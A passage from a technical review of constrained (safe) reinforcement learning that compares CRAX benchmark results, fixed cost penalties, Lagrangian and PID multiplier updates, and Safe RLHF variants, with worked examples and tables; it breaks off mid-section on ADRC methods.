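Tomilin and colleagues trained for much longer, 500 million steps, with ten runs per method. CRAX has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Three of the tasks are navigation tasks for a Point robot (Goal, Push and Circle). In two others, a humanoid has to stay below a speed limit (Velocity) or a low ceiling (Height). In the remaining three, a two-legged walker has to avoid hazard zones on its path (Pathway), a six-legged spider has to walk with some feet off the ground (Lift), and a robot arm has to reach a target without crossing hazards (Reach).

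The comparison covered PPO and seven methods that take cost into account. One subtracts a fixed penalty, which is discussed in the next section. PPO-PID is a Lagrangian method with a more responsive rule for updating the multiplier, and PPO-Sauté lets the agent observe how much of its cost budget remains. P3O raises a penalty for as long as the agent violates the constraint. CRPO switches between updates that raise reward and updates that cut cost, depending on whether the agent is within its budget.

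In this table, "Safe" is the share of the eight tasks on which a method's average cost was below 25. A method wins a task if it has the highest return of all methods below that limit on the task.

| Method | Level 1: wins | Level 1: safe | Level 2: wins | Level 2: safe | Level 3: wins | Level 3: safe | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 25% | 1 | 12% | 0 | 0% | 2 |
| PPO with fixed penalty | 0 | 88% | 0 | 38% | 1 | 25% | 1 |
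| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 88% | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 2 |
| PPO-PID | 0 | 100% | 0 | 50% | 1 | 88% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | 1 | 38% | 0 | 25% | 0 | 12% | 1 |
| P3O | 2 | 62% | 3 | 75% | 3 | 75% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 1 | 75% | 2 | 88% | 3 | 88% | 6 |
| CRPO | 1 | 75% | 2 | 62% | 0 | 38% | 3 |

In 2019, the Lagrangian methods were the obvious choice because only they came close to the budget. In CRAX, no method was the obvious choice. PPO-Lagrangian was again the most reliably safe, but it won only two of the 24 comparisons. On the hardest Goal task it earned 7.0, while P3O earned 56.0 and also stayed within the budget. P3O and FOCOPS won most often, but neither did well on every task. FOCOPS did well on navigation and on the robot arm, but it earned 877 on the easiest Pathway task, where P3O earned 9,137.

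Wins and safe shares can mislead. P3O won the hardest Lift task as the best safe policy, but its return was only 0.1, compared with 15.6 for PPO, which ignored the budget, so the winning policy was useless. The safe share also makes CRPO look less safe than it was. CRPO failed the safety condition on five of the eight hardest tasks (level 3), but on four of those five its cost was less than one unit over the budget. Allowing one extra unit would raise its safe share on level 3 from 38% to 88%.

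### How the price varies by task

Tomilin and colleagues' final scores also give a rough estimate of how much reward an agent gives up for safety on each task. The next table shows the highest return of any safe method other than PPO, divided by PPO's return.

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 0.94 | 2.44 | 2.18 |
| Point Push | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Point Circle | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
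| Reacher Reach | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Walker Pathway | 1.11 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Humanoid Height | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Spider Lift | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Safety reduced reward only a little where the robot could change its route slightly. In one episode of the easiest Goal task, the PPO agent drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while the CRPO agent steered around most of the hazards and reached 31. The loss was larger in Humanoid Velocity, where reward and safety both depend on speed. Running faster earns more reward, but exceeding the speed limit is a safety violation, so a robot that obeys the limit has to run more slowly.

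These ratios are optimistic because they are based on the best of seven methods, chosen after the results were known. Someone who had chosen PPO-Lagrangian in advance would have obtained an average of 69% of PPO's return on level 1, 41% on level 2 and 24% on level 3 across the eight tasks.

The values above 2 for Point Goal are another case in which PPO was a poor reference. Cautious agents may have earned more partly because they avoided the solid obstacles added in levels 2 and 3. But caution cannot be the whole explanation, because PPO-Sauté also earned about twice as much as PPO on both levels, and its cost on level 2 was higher than PPO's (127 compared with 97).

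All of these agents received sensor readings such as positions, speeds and distances to hazards. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS from small camera images on the easiest level. On the three navigation tasks, every method earned less reward with a camera mounted on the robot than with sensor readings, and less still with a camera placed outside it. The constrained methods also had more trouble staying within the budget. On the other five tasks, no method learned anything useful from images. Even unconstrained PPO failed, so the difficulty there lies at least partly in learning from images.

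### Budgets that do not bind

On three of the 24 CRAX tasks, PPO stayed within the budget even though it was not trained to do so. Its average cost was 20.2 on the easiest Height task, and 15.0 and 21.8 on the first two levels of Pathway. Both of PPO's wins come from these three tasks. If the constraint does not bind there, satisfying it requires no loss of reward.

PPO-Lagrangian earned a return of only 2,793 on the easiest Height task, compared with PPO's 5,230. In CRAX, a Lagrangian method's multiplier starts at zero and rises only when cost exceeds the budget. Tomilin and colleagues report that cost never exceeded the budget on this task in the training curves they examined, which included PPO-Lagrangian's, so the two agents should have learned much the same behavior. The gap is therefore probably due to implementation details or chance variation between runs rather than to the safety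 constraint.

A budget may still be binding even if a PPO agent stays within it. Unconstrained SAC exceeded the budget on the same Height task. Whether a constraint binds depends on the best possible policy, and PPO may stay within the budget only because it has not found the riskier behaviour that would earn more reward.

### Tightening and loosening the budget

Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. The agent adapted to each budget, and its return rose as the budget increased. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced return substantially more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

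For the best possible policies, this follows from the definition of a CMDP. Suppose the robot tosses a coin before each episode and then uses either the best policy for a budget of 15 or the best one for 35. Its average cost is at most 25, and its return is the average of the two, so the best policy for 25 must do at least as well:

$$J^*(25) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(J^*(15) + J^*(35)\right) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad J^*(25)-J^*(15) \ge J^*(35)-J^*(25)$$

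Tightening the constraint therefore lowers the best achievable reward by at least as much as loosening it by the same amount would raise it. Trained agents are not optimal, so this need not hold for them, but it did in CRAX.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, measured the effect of the budget in another way. Their agent, UCP, receives the budget as an input, so they could train it once per task and then test it with several budgets. These are its average returns on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks:

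| Task | Budget 0 | Budget 5 | Budget 15 | Budget 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 50.8 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 51.4 |
| Car Goal | 26.2 | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.3 |
| Point Button | 1.4 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 13.4 |
| HalfCheetah Velocity | 3,027 | 3,036 | 3,045 | 3,054 |

On Car Goal, the first five units of budget added 3.9 to the return and the last ten added only 1.1. Near-perfect safety barely reduced the return on Point Circle but eliminated nearly all of it on Point Button. UCP's budgets are stricter than those in a CMDP because it is designed to keep every episode within the budget, not just the average. With a budget of 25 on Car Goal, its average cost was only 11.0.

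The HalfCheetah result is compatible with that of Ji and colleagues, who found that constrained agents earned much less reward than PPO on velocity tasks. PPO exceeded the speed limit for most of the episode. Obeying the limit reduces reward, but once the robot does so, being allowed to break it for 25 steps out of 1,000 adds very little.

### How much of the gap is due to the algorithm?

Better algorithms have since narrowed the gap without loosening the budget. On Car Goal, Moghimi and Ávila Pires measured a return of 14.8 for PPO-Lagrangian, at a cost of 22.6. A plain Lagrangian version of their own agent, with the ordinary limit on average cost, earned 36.7 at a cost of 19.2. PPO-Lagrangian therefore earned less than half the return available within the budget. Both agents adjust a multiplier to enforce the same kind of constraint, so most of the difference must come from the underlying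 learner, which builds on SAC but predicts a whole distribution of future returns and costs instead of only an average.

A single setting can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Tomilin and colleagues ran most of their experiments with a PPO clip range of 0.3, which allows large policy updates. When they reduced it to 0.1 on the easiest Push task, PPO-Lagrangian's return rose from 25 to 81, while its cost stayed just under 25. Unconstrained PPO had earned 64.5 with the original setting. Compared with that result, the safety constraint appears to lower return by 39.5 with the original clip range and raise it by 16.5 with the smaller one, although the second comparison is unfair to PPO, whose clip range was not reduced.

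The reward a safe agent earns also depends on the policy it starts from. On the hardest Pathway task, safe agents trained from scratch became overly cautious and left much of their safety budget unused. Tomilin and colleagues then trained a PPO agent without constraints for half of the steps and started safe training from its policy. The resulting agents used more of the budget and earned more reward. On the Reach task, however, the same procedure left every method except FOCOPS over budget, and the agent always ignores safety during the first phase of training.

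## Can a fixed penalty in the reward replace a constraint?

With a fixed penalty on cost, an ordinary algorithm such as PPO or SAC can take safety into account without any changes:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi)$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ is the amount of return subtracted for each unit of cost. The designer sets it before training, and the penalized objective does not include the budget $d$. A fixed penalty can therefore replace the constraint only if some value of $\lambda$ leads the agent to the same policy as the budget would, and the designer can find that value.

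### The case for yes

The theoretical argument uses the Lagrangian, which adds the budget to the penalised objective:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_c(\pi) - d\right)$$

For a given $\lambda$, the extra term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so it doesn't change which policies maximize $L$. Let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $L$ that any policy reaches. A policy within the budget has $J_c(\pi) - d \le 0$, so its value of $L$ is at least its return. $D(\lambda)$ is therefore never lower than $J^*(d)$, the best return within the budget. The duality gap is the difference between the smallest $D(\lambda)$ and $J^*(d)$.

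Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that this gap is zero:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0} D(\lambda) = J^*(d)$$

The proof assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that at least one policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). The agent must also be free to choose any policy, including random ones. The proof describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Return and cost are linear in these frequencies, and any weighted average of two policies' frequencies can be achieved by some policy. This gives $J^*(d)$ the diminishing returns described in the previous section, which close the gap. The right coefficient is the slope of this curve at the budget, which is the rate at which the best achievable return increases with the budget.

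A neural network cannot represent every policy, but Paternain and colleagues show that this causes little loss if the network is flexible enough. If it can match any policy to within an error $\varepsilon$ in every state, the loss is at most proportional to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. They acknowledge that most networks in use do not meet this condition, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network cannot represent a policy that passes a hazard on the left half the time and on the right the other half.

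The result also requires a single, fixed set of dynamics. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the constraint must hold for every transition probability in a range. The gap is positive in this example and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

### The same value but a different policy

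A zero gap means that the two problems have the same optimal value. It does not mean that solving the penalised problem produces the right policy. Suppose an agent can follow policy A, with a return of 10 and a cost of 50, or policy B, with a return of 4 and a cost of 0. It can also toss a coin before each episode to choose between them. With a budget of 25, the best it can do is the even mixture, which has a return of 7 and a cost of 25. These are the penalised returns:

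| Penalty $\lambda$ | Policy A | Even mixture | Policy B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | A |
| 0.12 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | All tie |
| 0.14 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | B |

Any penalty below 0.12 selects A, whose cost is twice the budget, and any penalty above it selects B, which uses none of the budget. The theorem still holds, since $D(\lambda)$ is the larger of $10 - 25\lambda$ and $4 + 25\lambda$, and its minimum, at $\lambda = 0.12$, is 7, the return of the mixture. But at 0.12 the penalized return is the same for A, B and the mixture, so maximizing it doesn't single out the mixture.

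The four researchers who proved the duality result made this point two years later in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). Their example is an agent that has to monitor two regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible in a middle area, which it has to cross to get from one region to the other. It can solve the problem by choosing at random between the two moves available in each place, and it then spends a third of its time in each of the three places.

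No fixed weighting of the three places makes that behaviour the only optimal one. Suppose a step in the middle is worth 1. If one region is worth more than the other, the agent never goes back to the less valuable one. If both are worth the same amount above 1, it stays in one region. If both are worth the same amount below 1, it leaves each region at once and spends half its time in the middle, so it cannot spend a third of its time in each region. If all three places are worth 1, all policies earn the same reward.

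How much this matters depends on the other policies available. If the first example also had a policy C with a return of 8 and a cost of 25, any penalty between 0.08 and 0.16 would select C, and the designer would no longer have to find an exact value. A robot with continuous controls usually has many such intermediate policies, since it can drive a little slower or pass a little further from a hazard. The objection is strongest for tasks with a few very different strategies. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that it also applies to adaptive multipliers, because at any moment those methods are solving a penalised problem too.

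### Searching for the coefficient

Even when a suitable penalty exists, its value depends on how return trades off against cost, which depends on dynamics the agent has not yet learned. The designer therefore cannot derive the penalty from the budget before training, as Ray and colleagues objected. The right value also depends on the scale of the reward. If the designer doubles all rewards in the example of A and B, the critical penalty rises from 0.12 to 0.24, although the danger and the budget stay the same. Paternain and colleagues write that tuning such weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

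Designers usually solve this by trying several values, each in a full training run. This multiplies the number of environment steps, and every penalty that is too low produces an unsafe agent. Suppose the designer tries 0.01, 0.03 and 0.10 in runs of 10,000 episodes. An agent that settles on policy A early in each run takes about 500,000 unsafe steps per run, twice what the budget allows, before the designer has found a usable value. In a simulator the search only takes computing time, but on a real machine the unsafe steps cause the harm that the penalty is supposed to prevent.

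Achiam and colleagues showed early on how sensitive agents can be to the coefficient. They trained TRPO with penalties of 1, 5 and 50 and compared it with their constrained method, CPO. In one task, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. With a penalty of 1 it violated the constraint heavily, and with a penalty of 5 it avoided violations but never learned to earn any reward. This could be the jump from A to B, or a failure of exploration in which the penalty discouraged the robot from running before it had learned that running earns reward. The experiment also doesn't rule out a good penalty between 1 and 5, because it tested no values in that range.

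In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) searched more thoroughly for penalty weights. Their agent had to reach a goal in a video-game arena while meeting up to three requirements: looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time, and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, in every combination.

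| Requirements | Training runs | Environment steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | 21 million | All met the requirement, and many also did well on the main task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 147 million | 2 met both and did well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 1.03 billion | None met all three and did well |

The single requirement was easy because looking at the marker hardly interfered with reaching the goal, whereas lava was often in the way. A finer grid or a better search might have found more good combinations, as Roy and colleagues partly acknowledge, but each new requirement still multiplies the number of runs in a grid by seven.

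### One penalty for 24 tasks

CRAX shows what happens when nobody searches. The method that the previous section listed as PPO with a fixed penalty is called PPOCost, and Tomilin and colleagues gave it a coefficient of 1.0 on every task. Its average episode costs show why its share of safe tasks fell from 88% at level 1 to 38% and then 25%:

| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
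| Humanoid Velocity | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Walker Pathway | 7.8 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Point Circle | 11.9 | 9.3 | 38.1 |
| Humanoid Height | 15.0 | 33.8 | 57.5 |
| Reacher Reach | 19.8 | 51.4 | 36.4 |
| Point Goal | 10.2 | 50.2 | 87.5 |
| Spider Lift | 23.0 | 56.7 | 115.8 |
| Point Push | 150.8 | 333.0 | 418.0 |

With the same coefficient, PPOCost left nearly the whole budget unused on Humanoid Velocity and exceeded it sixfold on the easiest Push task. Its one outright success was on the hardest Pathway task, where it earned 4,303, about twice as much as the next best safe method.

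On the easiest Push task, PPOCost failed because it did not find the best policy for its own objective. It scored 26.9 at a cost of 150.8, while FOCOPS scored 64.3 at a cost of 24.4. Because the FOCOPS policy had both a higher score and a lower cost, it would have had the higher penalised return under any positive coefficient. The scores therefore do not fit the explanation that a coefficient of 1.0 was too high for Humanoid Velocity and too low for Point Push.

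On the easiest Velocity task, the discrepancy is reversed. Unconstrained PPO earned a return of 5,376 at a cost of 1,153, or 4,223 after a penalty of 1.0 per unit of cost. The more cautious PPOCost agent reached only about 2,220, so it should have run faster by its own objective. This may be because CRAX multiplies rewards by 0.1 during training. If the penalty was not scaled down too, its effective value was 10, which would explain the caution here but not the result on Point Push. Either way, a designer could not have predicted the agent's cost from the coefficient, even with a good idea of how return trades off against cost.

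The comparison puts fixed penalties at a disadvantage, since Tomilin and colleagues tuned the safety settings of several other methods on three tasks but did not report trying other values for the fixed penalty. But it does reflect the practical difference between the methods. On the easiest Goal task, they varied the learning rate of PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier tenfold, and the final cost stayed between 24.5 and 25.0.

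### When the budget is zero

A fixed penalty has a much easier job if no unsafe step is acceptable. In the example of A and B, a budget of zero makes B the right answer, and every penalty above 0.12 selects it. The designer no longer needs the right value, only one that is large enough. (Slater's condition fails here, since no policy has a negative cost, but the example does not depend on it.)

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) tested this case with two simulated vehicles. A wheeled vehicle had to follow a winding path that swings 2.5 metres to each side, while staying within 1.8 metres of its lane's centre. A quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop whose top lay above a 3-metre ceiling. SAC received a penalty of either 1 or 1,000 for each step outside the safe region. The table also includes SAC with an adaptive multiplier and a cost limit of zero.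 Each method had ten training runs, each tested over 1,000 episodes.

| Method | Wheeled vehicle: safe episodes | Sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, penalty 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| SAC, penalty 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |

The small penalty failed on the wheeled vehicle because it was smaller than the loss of reward the vehicle could avoid by leaving its lane. At the widest point of the path, a vehicle that stops at the edge of its lane is 0.7 metres off course, which lowers its reward by about 7.6 per step. Leaving the lane avoids that loss and incurs a penalty of only 1.

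The agent with the large penalty was far safer than the one with the adaptive multiplier on both tasks, and on the quadrotor it also followed the path more closely. This is the best experimental evidence for fixed penalties. However, the large penalty made the agent too cautious on the wheeled vehicle, where its error was twice that of the low-penalty agent. Safety did not require such a large error, because the paper's own provably safe method had an error of 0.53 metres with no unsafe episodes. The two penalties tested were so far apart that it is also unclear whether a penalty of 10 or 100 would have been safe with less loss of accuracy. The percentages describe only trained policies, so they do not measure how often the agents left the safe region while learning.

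### Ending the episode at a violation

Many simulators end the episode when a robot falls over. This also acts as a penalty, because the robot loses all the reward it could still have earned. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses early termination to enforce a constraint. The episode ends once the agent's total cost exceeds the budget, and the agent receives a fixed termination reward. The paper proves that if this reward is low enough, the best policy under early termination is also the best policy for the original constrained problem. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and a limit on the cost of each episode, rather than on the average cost across episodes.

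The termination reward matters because the implicit penalty varies over the episode. An agent that earns 1 per step in a 1,000-step episode loses 900 if it is stopped at step 100, but only 10 if it is stopped at step 990. If rewards are negative, such as −1 for every step before the goal, the agent even benefits from stopping early. Roy and colleagues warn of the same effect with ordinary penalties, which can teach an agent to end the episode as soon as possible.

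Unlike other penalties, early termination can cap the number of unsafe steps during training. If the first unsafe step ends the episode, 10,000 episodes can contain at most 10,000 unsafe steps, compared with 250,000 for an agent that uses its full budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode. The agent also wastes no data on situations it should never be in. Sun and colleagues show that, in problems with a finite number of states, early termination can reduce the worst-case loss of reward during learning, and the possible reduction grows with the share of states that are unsafe. If 40 of 100 states are unsafe, this loss can be smaller by a factor of about 1.6.

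The disadvantage of early termination is that the agent sees less of its environment. In a maze surrounded by lava, an untrained agent repeatedly dies near the start and rarely reaches more distant areas. Sun and colleagues therefore added a network that summarises the agent's recent experience, to help it generalise to unfamiliar states. They report better final performance and faster learning than methods that solve the constrained problem directly. However, their algorithm was also off-policy, unlike almost all earlier constrained methods, so early termination may explain only part of the improvement. For tasks with a budget, they prohibited every unsafe step, which works only if the agent can do the task without taking any.

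### Penalties in language-model training

The same choice arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives each answer a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness, and limits the average cost. As in standard RLHF, the objective also penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, weighted by a coefficient $\beta$.

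That extra term removes the sudden jump between A and B. Suppose a model has two possible answers to a prompt, with the same scores as A and B, and originally gives each half the time. For a fixed penalty $\lambda$, the best policy then satisfies:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \exp\left(\frac{6 - 50\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

With $\beta = 1$ and a penalty of 0.10, the model gives answer A 73% of the time, at an average cost of 37. A penalty of 0.12 gives the even mixture, and 0.14 lowers the average cost to 13. A fixed penalty can now produce the mixture, but someone still has to find the value 0.12. *Safe RLHF* avoids this search by adjusting the multiplier during training, based on a moving average of the cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same approach to models that process images as well as text, while *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the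 model's weights unchanged and makes the trade-off when the model generates its answer.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty but applies it only to the part of the average cost that exceeds the budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\max\left(0,\; J_c(\pi)-d\right)$$

In the original example of A and B, this change solves the problem. Using A more often raises the return without penalty until the average cost reaches 25. Beyond that point, each extra unit of cost adds 0.12 to the return but incurs a penalty of $\lambda$. Any $\lambda$ above 0.12 therefore selects the even mixture, even if it is much larger than necessary. If $\lambda$ is too low, the excess cost is still bounded. The best policy under this objective must score at least $J^*(d)$, so its excess cost is at most the return lost to the constraint, $J^*(\infty) - J^*(d)$, divided by $\lambda$.

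This version is less simple than a fixed penalty. The penalty depends on the policy's average cost, so the designer cannot build it into the reward for a single step, and the algorithm has to estimate that average throughout training. The penalty also applies at full strength as soon as the estimate crosses the budget, so a large coefficient can make successive updates change the policy in opposite directions.

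## How do Lagrangian methods set the penalty, and why do costs overshoot?

A fixed penalty fails mostly because nobody knows the right value before training. Lagrangian methods start with a guess and adjust it during training. One run can then replace a search over many penalties, but each adjustment comes only after the agent has incurred the cost.

### From a budget to a multiplier

The derivation starts from the Lagrangian of the previous section, $L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_c(\pi) - d\right)$. Take one policy and look for the $\lambda$ that makes $L$ smallest. If the policy is within the budget, $\lambda = 0$ does this, and $L$ equals the return. If the policy is over the budget, $L$ falls without limit as $\lambda$ grows. Maximising over policies after this step rules out every policy that exceeds the budget, which recovers the constrained problem:

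$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; L(\pi,\lambda) = J^*(d)$$

As Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, point out, the best multiplier for a fixed policy is therefore either zero or infinite, which is no use as a penalty. The duality result from the previous section allows the opposite order: first find the best policy for a given $\lambda$, then choose $\lambda$. The first step is now ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty. For the second, the algorithm moves $\lambda$ a little in the direction that lowers $L$:

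$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(C_k - d)\right)$$

Here $C_k$ is the average episode cost of policy $k$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The maximum keeps $\lambda$ from becoming negative, because a negative $\lambda$ would reward the agent for incurring cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violating the constraint. In practice, algorithms alternate between one round of policy updates and one change of the multiplier, rather than finding the best policy for each value of the multiplier. The literature calls them primal-dual methods because they alternate between updating the policy, which is the primal variable, and the multiplier, which is the dual variable.

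### The multiplier in PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian collects a batch of episodes, averages their cost and updates the multiplier. It has two critics, networks that estimate future reward and future cost, and uses them to compute two advantages for each action. The cost advantage $A_c$ is positive if the action leads to more cost than the policy's average behaviour. PPO's usual clipped update then runs on a combination of the two:

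$$A(s,a) = \frac{A_r(s,a) - \lambda A_c(s,a)}{1+\lambda}$$

Suppose a shortcut through a hazard has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1. With a multiplier of 0.5, the combined advantage is 1, so the update makes the shortcut more likely. With a multiplier of 3, the combined advantage is −0.25, so the update makes the shortcut less likely.

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ changes the size of the update but not the balance between reward and cost. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, include it because a large multiplier would otherwise change the policy too much. They also keep the reward and cost critics separate, because a single critic for the penalised reward would be out of date whenever the multiplier changed.

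### A multiplier that never settles

The two policies from the previous section illustrate how the update rule behaves. Policy A has a return of 10 and a cost of 50, policy B has a return of 4 and a cost of 0, and the budget is 25. Suppose the step size is 0.002 and the agent finds the best policy for the current multiplier in every round.

| Round | Multiplier | Penalised return of A | Penalised return of B | Policy chosen | Cost | Change in multiplier |
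|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | A | 50 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 7.5 | 4.0 | A | 50 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 4.0 | A | 50 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 2.5 | 4.0 | B | 0 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 4.0 | A | 50 | +0.05 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 2.5 | 4.0 | B | 0 | −0.05 |

The multiplier alternates between 0.10 and 0.15 from then on. The average cost from round 4 onward equals the budget, and the average return is 7, which matches the best mixture of A and B. Yet every other policy exceeds the budget by 25. Saving all these policies and drawing one at random for each episode would give a correct solution, but keeping only the last would give either A or B, depending on when training stopped.

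A smaller step size makes the multiplier steadier here, but the cost still jumps between 0 and 50. With a step size of 0.001, the agent uses policy A for five rounds before it first switches, and the multiplier then alternates between 0.10 and 0.125.

### Why the multiplier lags

A neural network policy changes gradually, so its cost usually rises and falls in waves rather than jumping. Stooke and colleagues explain the waves with control theory, the study of how to keep a quantity such as temperature at a chosen level. The multiplier equals its starting value plus $\eta$ times the sum of all past differences between cost and budget, as long as it has not reached zero. Control engineers call this integral control, and it is prone to lag. While the cost is above the budget, the multiplier keeps rising, even if the cost is already falling fast. The multiplier is highest when the cost returns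 to the budget, so the cost keeps falling until it is well below the budget. The multiplier then declines while the cost is below the budget, and is too small when the cost rises again.

A simplified version of their analysis shows the pattern. Let $\lambda^*$ be the multiplier at which the cost would stay constant, and let $a$ measure how strongly the policy responds to the penalty:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = -a(\lambda-\lambda^*), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \eta\,(C-d) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d^2C}{dt^2} = -a\eta\,(C-d)$$

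The last equation also describes a weight on a frictionless spring, which oscillates forever. If the cost first crosses the budget while the multiplier is still zero, the cost peaks at $\lambda^*\sqrt{a/\eta}$ above the budget, and each full oscillation takes $2\pi/\sqrt{a\eta}$. Quadrupling the step size $\eta$ would halve both the overshoot and the period. Real training has some damping, so the oscillations can die out.

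Stooke and colleagues saw costs swing, or overshoot and settle slowly, in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. More recently, Tomilin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with PPO-Lagrangian in CRAX and in Safety-Gymnasium, and its cost oscillated around the budget of 25 in both. A faster multiplier would reduce the lag, but Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs have relied on one that changes more slowly than the policy. They add that this slow change allows many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

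### Proportional and derivative terms

Their remedy is a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that adds a proportional (P) and a derivative (D) term to the integral (I) term:

$$\lambda_k = \max\left(0,\; K_P\,(C_k-d) + K_I\,I_k + K_D\max(0,\,C_k-C_{k-1})\right)$$

$$I_k = \max\left(0,\; I_{k-1} + C_k - d\right)$$

The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ are called gains. When $K_P$ and $K_D$ are zero, the method is the ordinary Lagrangian update with step size $K_I$.

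The proportional term depends only on the current excess, so it starts to shrink as soon as the cost falls. In the spring equation it adds $-aK_P\,dC/dt$, which acts as friction. The derivative term responds to rising cost and can raise the penalty before the cost reaches the budget. If the cost rises from 25 to 35 in one round, the derivative term adds $10K_D$, and if the cost falls from 45 to 35, it adds nothing. The plain rule makes the same correction in both cases. The integral term is still necessary because the other two are zero when the cost holds steady at the budget, and the agent usually needs a penalty to keep it there.

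Stooke and colleagues tested the controller on PPO in four Safety Gym environments. On a task where the four-legged Doggo robot presses buttons, a proportional gain of 1 damped the swings at each of four budgets from 50 to 200. On a harder Doggo task, they measured both final return and total excess cost during training for many values of $K_I$. The proportional term gave combinations of high return and low excess cost that the plain rule did not reach at any step size. In a separate test, the derivative term removed the overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit. These results were state of the art on Safety Gym in 2020.

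A controller cannot remove every kind of oscillation. In the worked example, the agent finds the best policy in each round, which is either A or B for every multiplier except 0.12. A PID controller could change when the agent switches between them, but neither policy has a cost of 25, so the cost could not settle there.

### Later tests of the PID rule

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) concluded that neither update rule is consistently better. They compared the two rules on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with two budgets per task and ten runs for each combination of task and budget. The average cost over the last 5% of training was within the budget in 12 of the 16 combinations with the plain rule and in 9 with PID. It was also within the budget in 9 with a constant multiplier, chosen for each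 budget after a sweep of 25 values.

This is weak evidence against PID control because the experiment made little use of the proportional and derivative terms. The derivative gain was zero and the proportional gain equalled the integral gain, whereas Stooke and colleagues used a proportional gain 100 times the integral gain in their Doggo button runs. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one setting. They also measured cost at the end of training, when a damped and an undamped controller may differ little.

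In the CRAX experiments, PID control reduced overshoot during training but did not make the final policy more likely to pass a strict safety test. On the easiest level, PPO-PID accumulated less excess cost during training than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the budget. At the end of training, however, PPO-Lagrangian was safe on 96% of the 24 task versions and PPO-PID on only 79%. PPO-PID exceeded the budget only slightly in its five failures, with average costs between 25.2 and 26.5.

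### A gradual target and an estimate of disturbances

Three papers from 2026 try to improve on these controllers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, applied active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). Their method makes two changes. First, it compares the cost with a target that starts at the agent's initial cost $C_0$ and moves smoothly to the budget. If the cost is not changing at the start, the target is:

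$$r(t) = d + (C_0-d)(1+c_r t)\,e^{-c_r t}$$

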